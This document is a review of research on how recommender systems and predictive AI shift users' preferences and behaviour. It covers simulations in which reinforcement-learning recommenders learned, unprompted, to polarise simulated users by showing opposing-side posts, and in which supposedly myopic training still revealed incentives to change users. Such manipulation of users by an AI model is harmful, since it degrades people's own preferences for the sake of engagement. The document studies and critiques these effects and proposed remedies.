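A myopic system can still change its users. Suppose every left-wing post made the user a little keener on left-wing posts. The myopic system would recommend them because they get clicks now, and the user would move left as a side effect. But the system has no incentive to give up clicks now for more clicks later. A system that does so is either gathering information about the user or changing the user in a way that will bring more clicks later.

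In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) described long-run optimisation as a growing trend and cited work on it at YouTube and Meta. By contrast, X's published feed score is a weighted sum of predicted reactions to a single post. It has no term for the post's effect on later behaviour, although the company may choose the weights with the long run in mind.

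### When a myopic system stops being myopic

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that making a system myopic does not reliably remove the incentive to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own output. In their terms, an incentive to cause such a change is *present* if the change would improve the system's performance. It is *revealed* if the training method would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* if not.

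One test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the software plays against its own past self. At each step, the software either cooperates or defects. Defecting always pays half a point more immediately, but having cooperated on the previous step adds a full point to the current one. Software that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per step, while software that always cooperates gets 0. A myopic system, which considers only the current step's reward, should defect every time.

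Basic training with a discount factor of 0 produced software that defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system and periodically replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. With large populations, the software often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still trained only on its immediate reward. Copies that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit when the worst performers were replaced, so they tended to survive.

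Even without selection, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. A program that rarely changes its action mostly cooperates just after having cooperated, when payoffs are high, so its estimate of the value of cooperating includes a reward that the previous action produced.

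This matters for recommenders because companies also select among versions. If a company runs several versions for months, each on its own group of users, and keeps the one with the best final figures, it may favour a version that has changed its users, even if every version is trained only on the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test that case.

One simulation models a simple news service. Whenever the recommender puts an article at the top, the user's interest in that topic rises. Types of user who like the top article visit more often, while other types visit less often. The recommender is trained to predict clicks. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made it accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent.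 Below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

After a few hundred simulation steps, the whole audience typically consisted of a single type of user. A recommender can therefore become more accurate because the users it predicts badly leave, even if nobody's preferences change. Prediction error among active users on a real platform could fall for the same reason, so a study of preference shift also has to track the users who leave.

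Krueger and colleagues stress that users drift in this simulation "by construction", because its rules make every top article increase interest. The only finding is the difference between training methods. The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which keeps moving each copy of the software to a different environment so that it can't benefit from changes it made earlier. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

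### Learning to polarise simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that maximise long-run engagement openly. They began with a causal influence diagram, which represents decisions as squares, rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles, with arrows for cause and effect. In simplified form, their diagram contains two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

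- recommendation → recorded clicks → reward
- recommendation → user's opinions → later recorded clicks → reward

The designers want the software to use only the route through recorded clicks. The route through opinions exists because the user's opinions affect later clicks, even though the software doesn't record those opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because he recognised his friends in the photographs. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

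They define user tampering as *learnable* if the software can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's opinions. The software *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not affect opinions. Applying this definition directly requires a simulation, because only a simulation can provide that second world.

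In one simulation, the software recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It trains on five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Posts from the opposing side make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The software uses Q-learning and has no built-in information about this effect.

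For left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-phase plan. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's leaning. For most of the second quarter it recommended right-wing posts, although these got few clicks, and then it switched to left-wing posts for the rest of the session. For right-wing users, it learned the same plan with left and right swapped. For centrists, whom it could not polarise, it followed their initial preferences. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

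The second phase is the most informative because the software gave up clicks after it had already identified the user's leaning. The need to learn more about the user is therefore a poor explanation. Giving up those clicks made sense only as a way to get more clicks later.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommends posts at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. They think its results make matters worse, because the software kept learning to polarise users even though other policies got a similar number of clicks. But the crude policy also polarises partisan users by accident, because about a third of its random posts come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many clicks a policy with no polarising effect would have got.

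The main objection to this experiment is that its simulated users were programmed to become polarised. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model greatly simplified but base it on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation. That research is about political attitudes, so the model also has to assume that a more extreme attitude makes a user more likely to click. If opposing posts had made users more moderate or driven them off the platform, the same software would have learned to avoid showing those posts. The experiment shows that a standard learning method can discover and exploit such a weakness in users without being instructed to, but it gives no evidence about how many real people have that weakness.

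The simulation also had only five kinds of user, three possible actions and one effect to discover, whereas a real feed would have to detect a small, delayed effect among thousands of other influences. Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The neural-network versions that large platforms would need have no such guarantee, so they might not find the effect.

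### Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted a way to detect unwanted preference shifts before a provider deploys a new recommender. They represented each user's tastes and each item as directions on a circle, with higher engagement when the two are close. Based on a theory from economics, they assumed that users partly choose their tastes for convenience. Simulated users who expect to see mostly one kind of item move toward liking it.

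The users' preferences start near 130 degrees. Their choices are less random when their preferences are near 80 degrees, and especially near 270 degrees, so it is easier to get high engagement from users there. The simulation's design therefore includes Russell's premise that some preferences make people more predictable.

Carroll and colleagues measured engagement in each simulation. They also valued the items the user chose, first by the tastes the user started with and then by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls natural preferences. Low values mean that the user has come to choose things they would not otherwise have liked.

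| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one by gathering users into one region of the circle. The users' eventual choices had about zero value when judged by their initial tastes. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but not as far.

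The penalty adds the other two valuations to the objective, so the recommender also gains from items that the user would have liked anyway. This kept users much closer to their initial and natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-run recommender lost 30 per cent of its engagement, which a company already using long-run optimisation would probably notice. Compared with the unpenalised myopic system, the loss was only about 8 per cent.

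Nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly, so the researchers also tried to infer them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how preferences would change under recommenders the users had never encountered. When tested on the simulated users, a penalised recommender trained only against this network scored 15.52 on the three measures combined, almost as high as the 16.05 for one trained on the users themselves.

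The network was less reliable at evaluating recommenders. It correctly ranked the penalised long-run system above the unpenalised one, but it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. An auditor relying on it would have identified the worse system but underestimated how bad it was. The method also requires an assumption about how people's choices follow from their preferences, which is hard to check outside a simulation.

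Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users. The size of the simulated preference shift is therefore little evidence of what happens on real platforms, as with the simulation of user tampering. Their method of estimating shifts in advance and including them in the objective could still be useful on those platforms.

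The penalty can't distinguish manipulation from education. If good recommendations lead someone to discover a love of jazz, that person has moved away from both baselines, and the system is penalized. The paper treats this as an acceptable drawback of being cautious.

### Changes that need no incentive

Earlier simulations had produced narrowing behaviour from systems with no long-run objective. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) models users whose preferences can't change. Each user picks one new item per step, weighing its appeal against its position on the list. A user chooses the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them more than six times as strongly.

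The researchers compared several common types of recommender with an ideal one that knows exactly what each user would enjoy. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. When a recommender trained only once, similar users briefly became more alike than under the ideal system, and then the difference faded. When it retrained at every step on the behaviour it had influenced, users became more alike than under the ideal system, and the difference grew without making them better off. The users whose behaviour had converged most also tended to get less out of the system.

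On average, these users already knew 98 per cent of an item's value to them, so they had little need for recommendations, but the order of the list still changed what they chose. Convergence in a platform's logs is therefore weak evidence of a preference shift, because it can appear when nobody's tastes have changed.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose tastes can change. In the reinforcing case, clicking on an item slightly raises the user's interest in it, and passing over it slightly lowers that interest. An interest of 0 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of a click, and an interest of 1 to 73 per cent. If each response shifts interest by 0.01, an item at 1 gains an average of 0.0046 every time the user sees it, and an item at −1 loses the same amount. Small initial preferences therefore grow, and with enough repetition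 the user's interest in an item ends up at one extreme or the other.

In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the choice of recommender affected only how fast the user's interests drifted to extremes. The simulated service displayed five items at a time from a pool of 100. With every method except random selection, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. Random recommendations also led to extremes, but slowly, because each item appeared only about once in twenty steps. Interests drifted faster when the system knew the user's current interests perfectly than when it had to learn them.

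The penalty that Carroll and colleagues proposed treats tastes under random recommendations as natural and relatively safe. Jiang's model challenges that assumption, because a random feed leads users' tastes to the same end point, only more slowly.

A continual supply of new items can prevent the drift by letting the system limit how often it repeats any item. The supply must grow faster for some methods than for others. The system with perfect knowledge kept driving interests to extremes at every growth rate the researchers tried, because it could pick users' favourites without exploring other items.

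Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, worked out mathematically what happens when people move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. Preferences and items are again directions, and affinity is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation:

new preference = old preference + η × affinity × item

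The result is then rescaled to its original length. The number η sets how impressionable the user is. If the system keeps recommending the same item, the tangent of the angle between the user and the item shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time. Suppose η is 0.1 and the user starts 60 degrees from the item, with an affinity of 0.5. After ten recommendations, the angle is about 34 degrees and the affinity is about 0.83. After twenty, the angle is about 14 degrees and the affinity is about 0.97.

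In this model, almost any item that a user mildly likes will eventually become an excellent match, even if the system learns nothing about the user. High engagement is therefore no evidence that the system found the right item. If the service gives each person the available item nearest their tastes, people with slightly different tastes converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. Whereas polarisation leaves people at two poles, mode collapse may leave them around many items, but the variety around each item disappears.

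They then consider a different objective, keeping the user's preferences unchanged. Recommending only the closest item fails because the user drifts toward it. Randomly mixing suitable items can work if their effects on the user cancel out. For a user halfway between two items 60 degrees apart, showing each item half the time keeps preferences approximately in place, provided that users become less impressionable as they see more items.

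Krueger and colleagues distinguish giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because good arguments and evidence also change what people want.

### Accurate recommendations that become boring

In Jiang's model, users who are hooked never tire of anything. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* (Knight, 2026) assumes instead that people enjoy a style of music more as they get used to it, up to a point, and then less as it becomes stale.

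This creates two ways for a platform to go wrong. The first is to judge a change too soon. Platforms usually test changes for weeks or months, while tastes can take years to form. Knight's example is hip-hop, which took two decades to become the top-selling genre in the United States. A service that recommended early hip-hop to disco fans in 1978 would have seen low engagement, correctly predicted that they would not enjoy it yet, and dropped it.

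The second is mistaking the effects of its own recommendations for fixed tastes. In an invented example, a listener rates a familiar genre at 5 out of 10 because the service plays it constantly, but would rate it at 8 after a rest. The listener rates an unfamiliar genre at 3, but would rate it at 9 after ten hearings. The service predicts 5 and 3 and plays the familiar genre, and both predictions are accurate for as long as it keeps doing this. Knight calls the result a self-confirming equilibrium. As in a performatively stable model, the data never contradict the system's predictions.

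Knight finds that a moderate amount of prediction error improves such a listener's long-run welfare, because a service that sometimes plays the "wrong" song gives the listener a break from the old genre and a chance to hear the new one. Too much error makes the recommendations useless. Jiang and colleagues had found nearly the reverse for their simulated users. Adding a little noise to a perfectly informed system made those users' interests drift faster, because the noise helped the system find more habit-forming items. The same design change helps one simulated user and harms the other, and further simulation cannot establish which of them real people resemble.

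Knight's model uses no platform data. Salvador (2026) notes in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* that a service could also introduce variety on purpose instead of relying on mistakes. In *The Shrinking Sweet Spot*, Di Matteo and Sacco (2026) ask why some national music markets stay diverse while others converge on formulas. They argue that exposure, social influence, institutional gatekeepers and algorithms interact, which would make it hard to blame a recommender for a narrow market.

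Knight's theory makes two testable predictions. Listeners should tire faster of playlists chosen by an engagement-maximising system than of those chosen by human curators, and the system's choices should be narrower. Salvador reports that the paper proposes comparing the two kinds of playlist while tracking how people respond to different amounts of exposure. That would measure the familiarity curve that Knight had to assume.

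## Experiments on people who are told they have been predicted

Experiments can measure how people respond to a recommender, which simulations have to assume, but the settings are usually small and artificial. In most of the experiments below, participants know about a prediction and act on it, and the researchers vary only what participants believe about the prediction or the system behind it.

### One box or two

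Naito and Shirado adapted their choice game from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A player sees two boxes, A and B, and may take both or only Box B. Box A holds $1. An AI system has supposedly predicted the player's choice in advance. Box B holds $3 if the system predicted that the player would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. The player doesn't know the prediction but knows that the contents of Box B can no longer change.

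| | Box B holds $3 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays a dollar more than taking only Box B, whatever Box B holds. In the comparison groups, a random device determined what Box B held, so participants had no reason to leave Box A behind.

In Study 1, which had 200 participants, the AI appeared as a robot whose eyes followed the cursor. Of those who faced the AI, 41 per cent gave up the sure dollar, compared with 26 per cent of those who faced a random wheel. Study 2 followed about ten months later with 601 new participants and no robot. Half of the AI group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot that asked about a recent expensive purchase and their attitude to risk. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to finish by saying it knew what the person would do next. The chat made no difference, as 42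 per cent of those who had it gave up the dollar, compared with 45 per cent of those who read only that an AI had predicted their choice. In the random groups, 15.3 per cent gave it up.

Across the two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. The share of people who gave up the dollar changed by a smaller factor, from about 18 per cent when facing a random device to about 43 per cent when facing the AI. The pooled figure averages two rather different results, since the odds roughly doubled in Study 1 and more than quadrupled in Study 2.

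Naito and Shirado put the cost at between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent of earnings, compared with a group in which everybody takes both boxes. The range is wide because leaving the dollar behind loses a quarter of a person's earnings if the two boxes hold $4 in total, but all of them if they hold $1. Compared with the random groups, where some people also left the dollar, the AI label cost about 25 cents a person.

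Study 3 presented 303 people with three imaginary situations. In one, an employer has predicted whether you will attend interviews elsewhere and has already used that prediction to decide whether to make you an offer. Another company now invites you to an interview. The other situations involved a mobile data coupon and a choice of freelance tasks. People chose the equivalent of leaving the dollar in 10.6 per cent of cases when there was no predictor, 26.7 per cent when the predictor was an AI, and 36.6 per cent when it was a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

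Participants in Study 3 had no money at stake, and some seem to have misread the scenario. One declined the second interview so as not to "jeopardize" an offer that the company in the scenario had already decided on. Another expected the AI to screen them out if they applied for both freelance tasks, although it had already made its prediction. Misreading is a less likely explanation in Studies 1 and 2, where participants had to pass a comprehension check.

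None of the studies used a real predictor. In Study 1, the software "predicted" that everyone would take only Box B, and it was wrong about 59 of the 100 people who faced it. The effect therefore comes entirely from what people believed. Naito and Shirado expect that a system with a proven record might have a stronger effect.

### Is leaving the dollar a mistake?

Causal and evidential reasoning give different answers. A player who reasons causally looks at what a choice will bring about, and should take both boxes because the choice can't change what is in Box B. Evidential reasoning is based on what a choice indicates. If the predictor is usually right, taking only Box B is a sign that the box is full. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, people who take only Box B earn $2.70 on average, and people who take both boxes earn $1.30. For this reason, Naito and Shirado decline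 to call the one-box choice irrational.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues instead that a player should take both boxes when facing the kind of predictor somebody could build today, which would use ordinary statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. He makes an exception for a predictor that fully simulates the player's thoughts. On some views of consciousness, the simulation would itself be conscious, and a player could not tell whether they were the person or the simulation. Because the simulation's choice determines what goes into the box, even causal reasoning would then favour taking only one.

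The players in these experiments had less reason to take one box than Nozick's readers did, because the possible prize was only three times the guaranteed one. If the AI is right with probability p, evidential reasoning values one box at 3p dollars and both boxes at 1 + 3(1 − p) dollars, so one box is worth more only if p is above two thirds. After choosing, the AI groups in Study 2 estimated the system's accuracy at about 62 per cent on average. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14, so a player with the average belief should take both boxes by either kind of reasoning. Some players must have estimated the accuracy at above two thirds, but those who took one box did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than the others did.

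Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers differ from two-boxers in treating their choice as revealing what they were going to do all along. A statistical model that mixes causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices best. The estimated weight on evidential reasoning was 0.68 in the AI groups and 0.44 in the random groups, but there was only an 82.6 per cent probability that it was really higher in the AI groups, which they accept is not decisive.

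Naito and Shirado quote six one-boxers as representative, and three of them were trying to do the opposite of what they thought the AI had predicted. They guessed that it had predicted the cautious choice of taking both boxes, so they took only Box B. If they guessed right, Box B was empty and they got nothing. Although these players were trying to defy the prediction, their choice counts in the data as a sign of the AI's authority. This motive may also help explain why people with a greater taste for risk were more likely to take one box, while beliefs about free will made no difference.

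Neal also cites Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, who suggested in 1992 that people may be more inclined to take only one box when they don't know what is in it. But far fewer people in the random groups left the dollar behind, even though they faced the same uncertainty.

### Five rounds with the same prediction

The players in Studies 1 to 3 were responding to a reward for being the sort of person the system would predict to take one box. They had no stated prediction to conform to. Study 4, the five-round game in which the AI's fixed predictions grew more accurate, came closer to testing conformity. Its 201 participants learned the prediction and the outcome after each round. The AI always predicted one box for half of them and both boxes for the other half.

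The predictor's accuracy rose mainly among people it always predicted would take both boxes. The share of this group taking only Box B fell to 30.6 per cent by the last round, while the share hardly changed among people it always predicted would take only Box B. Naito and Shirado describe the result as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

But the players may simply have been learning from their payoffs. Those who took only Box B got $0 if it was empty, which gave them good reason to switch, and $3 if it was full, which gave them little reason to try for $4. In a cleaner test, experimenters would tell people the prediction before they chose and pay them the same whatever the prediction was.

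The final rate of 30.6 per cent is twice the rate in the random groups of Study 2, and Naito and Shirado take this as evidence that the AI keeps its authority even after repeated failures. But the comparison is between people who had played five rounds and people in a different study who had played once. Participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy also stayed at about 58 per cent throughout, close to its actual accuracy.

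### Advertisements as labels

A person who believes a prediction may change their view of themselves as well as their choice. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied this in *An Audience of One* using behaviourally targeted advertisements, which are chosen for a person using their searches, browsing or shopping. The idea came from research on social labels. In The Conversation, the researchers described a classic experiment in which people were more likely to make a second donation if someone called them "charitable" after the first. An advertisement can imply a label without stating it, because someone who knows the advertisement was chosen based on their browsing can infer what the advertiser thinks of them.

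Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of four studies. After ten minutes online, 188 students saw the same advertisement for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on demographic characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advertisement implied they had sophisticated tastes in food and that they would buy a discount coupon. The demographic group was no more interested in the coupon than the group given no explanation.

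The age-and-gender group shows that knowing about the targeting is not enough by itself. But students told that the advertisement was chosen because of their browsing might also infer that the restaurant's food would suit them, and want the coupon for that reason, with no change in self-image. Another study in the series makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. People who thought that an advertisement for an environmentally friendly product reflected their browsing saw themselves as greener, and they also took more interest in giving money to an environmental charity, which the product's suitability would not explain.

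The label had to be believable to have an effect. Targeted advertisements for outdoor products did not affect people with no interest in the outdoors, and Summers and colleagues conclude that the targeting must be at least moderately accurate. This limits how far a provider could change people by mislabelling them. It also means that people are more likely to conform to a system's labels as it learns more about them, because the labels become more credible. An occasional hiker who sees an advertisement for boots may feel more outdoorsy and buy them. The purchase then looks like a correct prediction, but it reflects both the hiker's existing interest and the effect of the advertisement.

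In everyday use, people often don't know why they are seeing an advertisement. Advertisers in the United States mark behavioural targeting with a small blue triangle, but according to Ohio State University, surveys at the time suggested that few people knew what it meant. People who don't know that an advertisement was targeted at them can't adopt the label it implies. A student's intention to buy a coupon minutes after seeing an advertisement is also weak evidence of a lasting change in preferences.

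### Ratings that follow the displayed number

Some services display the rating they expect a person to give. The person's own rating may drift toward it through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films they had already rated. People who saw no prediction mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When people saw a "prediction" one point above or below their earlier rating, their new ratings moved in the same direction. However, people could detect systems that manipulated predictions.

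Those participants were remembering films they had already seen, so the number may have affected their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested people on something new in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*. In their first experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Some read beforehand that a recommender had predicted they would give it 1.5, and others read that it had predicted 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The average rating was 2.78 in the group shown the low prediction, 3.48 in the group shown the high one, and 3.22 among people who saw no prediction.

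Other participants saw the predicted rating only after the episode, and it had about the same effect, with average ratings of 2.88 and 3.43. It could not have changed how much they had enjoyed watching, so it most likely affects how people turn an experience into a star rating. A drift in ratings toward predictions is therefore weak evidence that people's tastes have changed.

The experiment also varied how reliable the system seemed. When the researchers said it was in an early stage of development, the gap between the high and low groups shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the work, concludes that the effect depends on perceived reliability and so is not purely numerical. The evidence for this is weaker than for the anchoring itself.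 With about 30 people in each group, a difference that large between the two gaps would occur by chance roughly one time in five.

Two further experiments reproduced the main effect. In one, 197 people saw a working recommender's predictions, which researchers had either left unchanged, raised by 1.5 points or lowered by 1.5 points. Ratings ended up 0.40 above the true prediction when it had been raised and 0.12 below it when it had been lowered. Accurate predictions produced almost the same ratings as no prediction. In the sitcom experiment, the low number had shifted ratings more than the high one, but this did not replicate with real predictions. The two shifted ratings about equally, and among people who watched one particular comedy, the high number shifted them more.

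In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes, with distortions of several sizes. On average, each point of distortion moved a rating by 0.35 of a point. At that rate, someone who would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction would give it 3.35 if the service showed a prediction of 4. The service would record an error of 0.65 instead of its real error of 1, so it would look more accurate than it is. If it trained on that rating and showed 3.35 to the next person with the same tastes, that person would give the film about 3.12. As in the earlier click example, the original mistake fades with retraining. It would last only if something kept renewing it, such as a provider that always inflated the displayed ratings.

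Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical displays of a predicted rating biased people less than numbers did, although no design removed the bias. The bias arose partly because the prediction used the same scale as people's own ratings, which again suggests that people are partly copying a number.

Moving toward a system's prediction does more harm when people know their own tastes better than the system does, as members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, did. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared members' guesses about films they said they had not seen with the ratings they gave at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions. Stronger recommenders that the researchers trained on the site's data had correlations between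 0.54 and 0.59, and ranked a member's films about as well as the member did.

A guess might come true because the person remembers it and rates the film to match. To check, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated years earlier but later said they had not seen. The new guesses could not have influenced the old ratings, yet the two had a correlation of 0.67. A weakness of the sample is that only 551 of the 26,020 guesses led to a usable rating, and people tend to watch films they expect to like.

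Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier field experiment on MovieLens by Guy Aridor and others, which found that recommendations changed what members expected of films they had not seen and, through those expectations, what they watched. This effect matters more than a nudged star rating because it occurs before the choice. But it doesn't require a change in taste. A recommendation is evidence about a film, and people who revise their expectations may simply be using that evidence.

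### Acting on a false match score

OkCupid's experiment with altered match scores is closer to everyday life than any of the laboratory studies. The users were on a real dating site for their own purposes, and the outcome was the messages they sent each other, not ratings on a scale. Part of the drift in ratings comes from people copying the number they see, but that can't explain why pairs given a false score of 90 per cent wrote to each other more.

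The result is good evidence that people act on a prediction about themselves when they cannot check it, even if they were only giving each other a chance. To test whether the false score also changed how much people liked each other, the site could have corrected it after several dates and compared the pairs with others who had the same true score and had also met. If the misinformed pairs still liked each other more, the false score would have affected their feelings as well as their messaging.

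The false scores could work only because users believed they were real. Across these experiments, belief in the source seems to matter. An implausible advertisement had no effect, and a recommender that sounded unfinished had little. The chatbot in the box game also had no effect, but although it was designed to seem perceptive, it had not raised people's confidence in the AI. They estimated the AI's accuracy at 62.9 per cent after the chat and 62.1 per cent without it.

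Most feeds don't show users a score or an explicit statement about themselves. Users still form beliefs about the system from what it shows them, and those beliefs can make them less likely to do what it predicted, as well as more likely.

### Users who try to train the system

Someone who knows that a service is learning from their behaviour can change the behaviour to influence what it learns. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with a music player the researchers had built. After exclusions, 657 participants each listened to two five-minute sessions of songs. The player chose the songs at random for everyone, so any difference in behaviour came from what the researchers told participants about the algorithm.

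Before the second session, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. They liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average. Others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and they liked or disliked 6.4 on average. Participants who got no information fell in between. A provider that treated likes as a simple measure of taste would have drawn different conclusions about these groups, even though they differed only in what they had read about the algorithm.

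Cen and colleagues also varied what participants stood to gain. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Those expecting recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment during the session to teach the system more about themselves.

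Cen and colleagues argue that the results can't be explained mainly by participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet people who read them used the like and dislike buttons less. People who expected recommendations also made more use of controls, such as pause, that no instruction mentioned.

However, the news that the algorithm was tracking likes mattered about equally to people who expected recommendations and people who didn't, which Cen and colleagues call surprising. If people were using likes to get better recommendations, it should have mattered most to those who expected some. People who have learned to train Spotify may behave the same way out of habit, even when they have nothing to gain. Or people may try to make themselves understood by any system that seems to be tracking them, whether or not they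 benefit. Either way, their behaviour depended on their beliefs about the algorithm, but their motive is less certain than the word "strategic" implies.

Participants showed some sign of self-interest. The promise of recommendations led people who used music services more than once a week to like or dislike 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. Age made less difference than the researchers had expected. People over 35 also responded to the promise, although younger people relied more on quick skips.

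In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they also changed their behaviour with algorithms in mind in ordinary life. Some browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of the same, and some did not want an algorithm to pigeonhole them. The survey question may have encouraged such answers, because it gave examples of people talking to their algorithm or hiding things from it. This makes the survey's estimate of how common the behaviour is less reliable than the music experiment's evidence that it exists.

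This behaviour can be mistaken for several of the other mechanisms. Suppose a listener enjoys an old pop song but skips it to avoid a week of similar recommendations. The service records a dislike and correctly predicts that the listener will skip the song again. In the logs, it looks as if the service has learned the listener's taste. A researcher who knew that the listener had once played the song to the end might instead suspect a preference shift. To find out, the service could tell a random group of users, truthfully, that nothing they play today will affect their recommendations. If they skip the song less often than other users do, some of the other users' skips were attempts to influence their recommendations.

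## Experiments with writing suggestions and conversational assistants

A keyboard that suggests words predicts what its user will type next many times a minute. These suggestions can change what people write because tapping one is easier than typing a different word, whereas a dating site's match score affects people only if they believe it. Language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, now produce many of these suggestions, and the same kind of model runs the chatbots that give advice and recommend products. Researchers can therefore compare, in nearly the same medium, how users are influenced by systems that favor the most probable text, something a sponsor or designer has chosen, or whatever wins the user's approval.

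### Predictable words

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people each caption 12 photographs on their own touchscreens. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions, showed none for another four, and showed them only when the model was fairly confident for the remaining four. The model had learned from other people's captions and had no access to the photographs, so it could only suggest what captions usually contain.

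The researchers counted a word as predictable if it was among the model's three suggestions before the writer had typed its first letter. They counted predictable words in every caption, including those written with suggestions hidden. As in the frozen-model test, any improvement in the predictions must come from changes in what people wrote. With suggestions hidden, 55 per cent of words were predictable, compared with 61 per cent when suggestions were always on.

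Most of the change came from words that people left out. Captions written with constant suggestions had on average 1.1 fewer unpredictable words (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6) but only 0.4 more predictable ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Arnold and colleagues suspect that suggestions lead people to skip words. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested and tap it, leaving out "green". Saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because captions were longest when people had to type every letter.

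The writers didn't seem to mind. When asked which keyboard had helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they picked the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one without any 20 times. They also left fewer typing errors when they had suggestions. The keyboard is meant to save typing, so the plainer captions are a side effect as well as an example of writers conforming to predictions.

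### Whose writing counts as probable?

A language model's most probable text is closer to some people's writing than to others'. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each on their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, provided autocomplete suggestions to 65 of them, chosen at random.

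The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food to Indian writers, and Christmas as the first festival, although the researchers had not asked it for Western suggestions. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer typed something that pointed to India.

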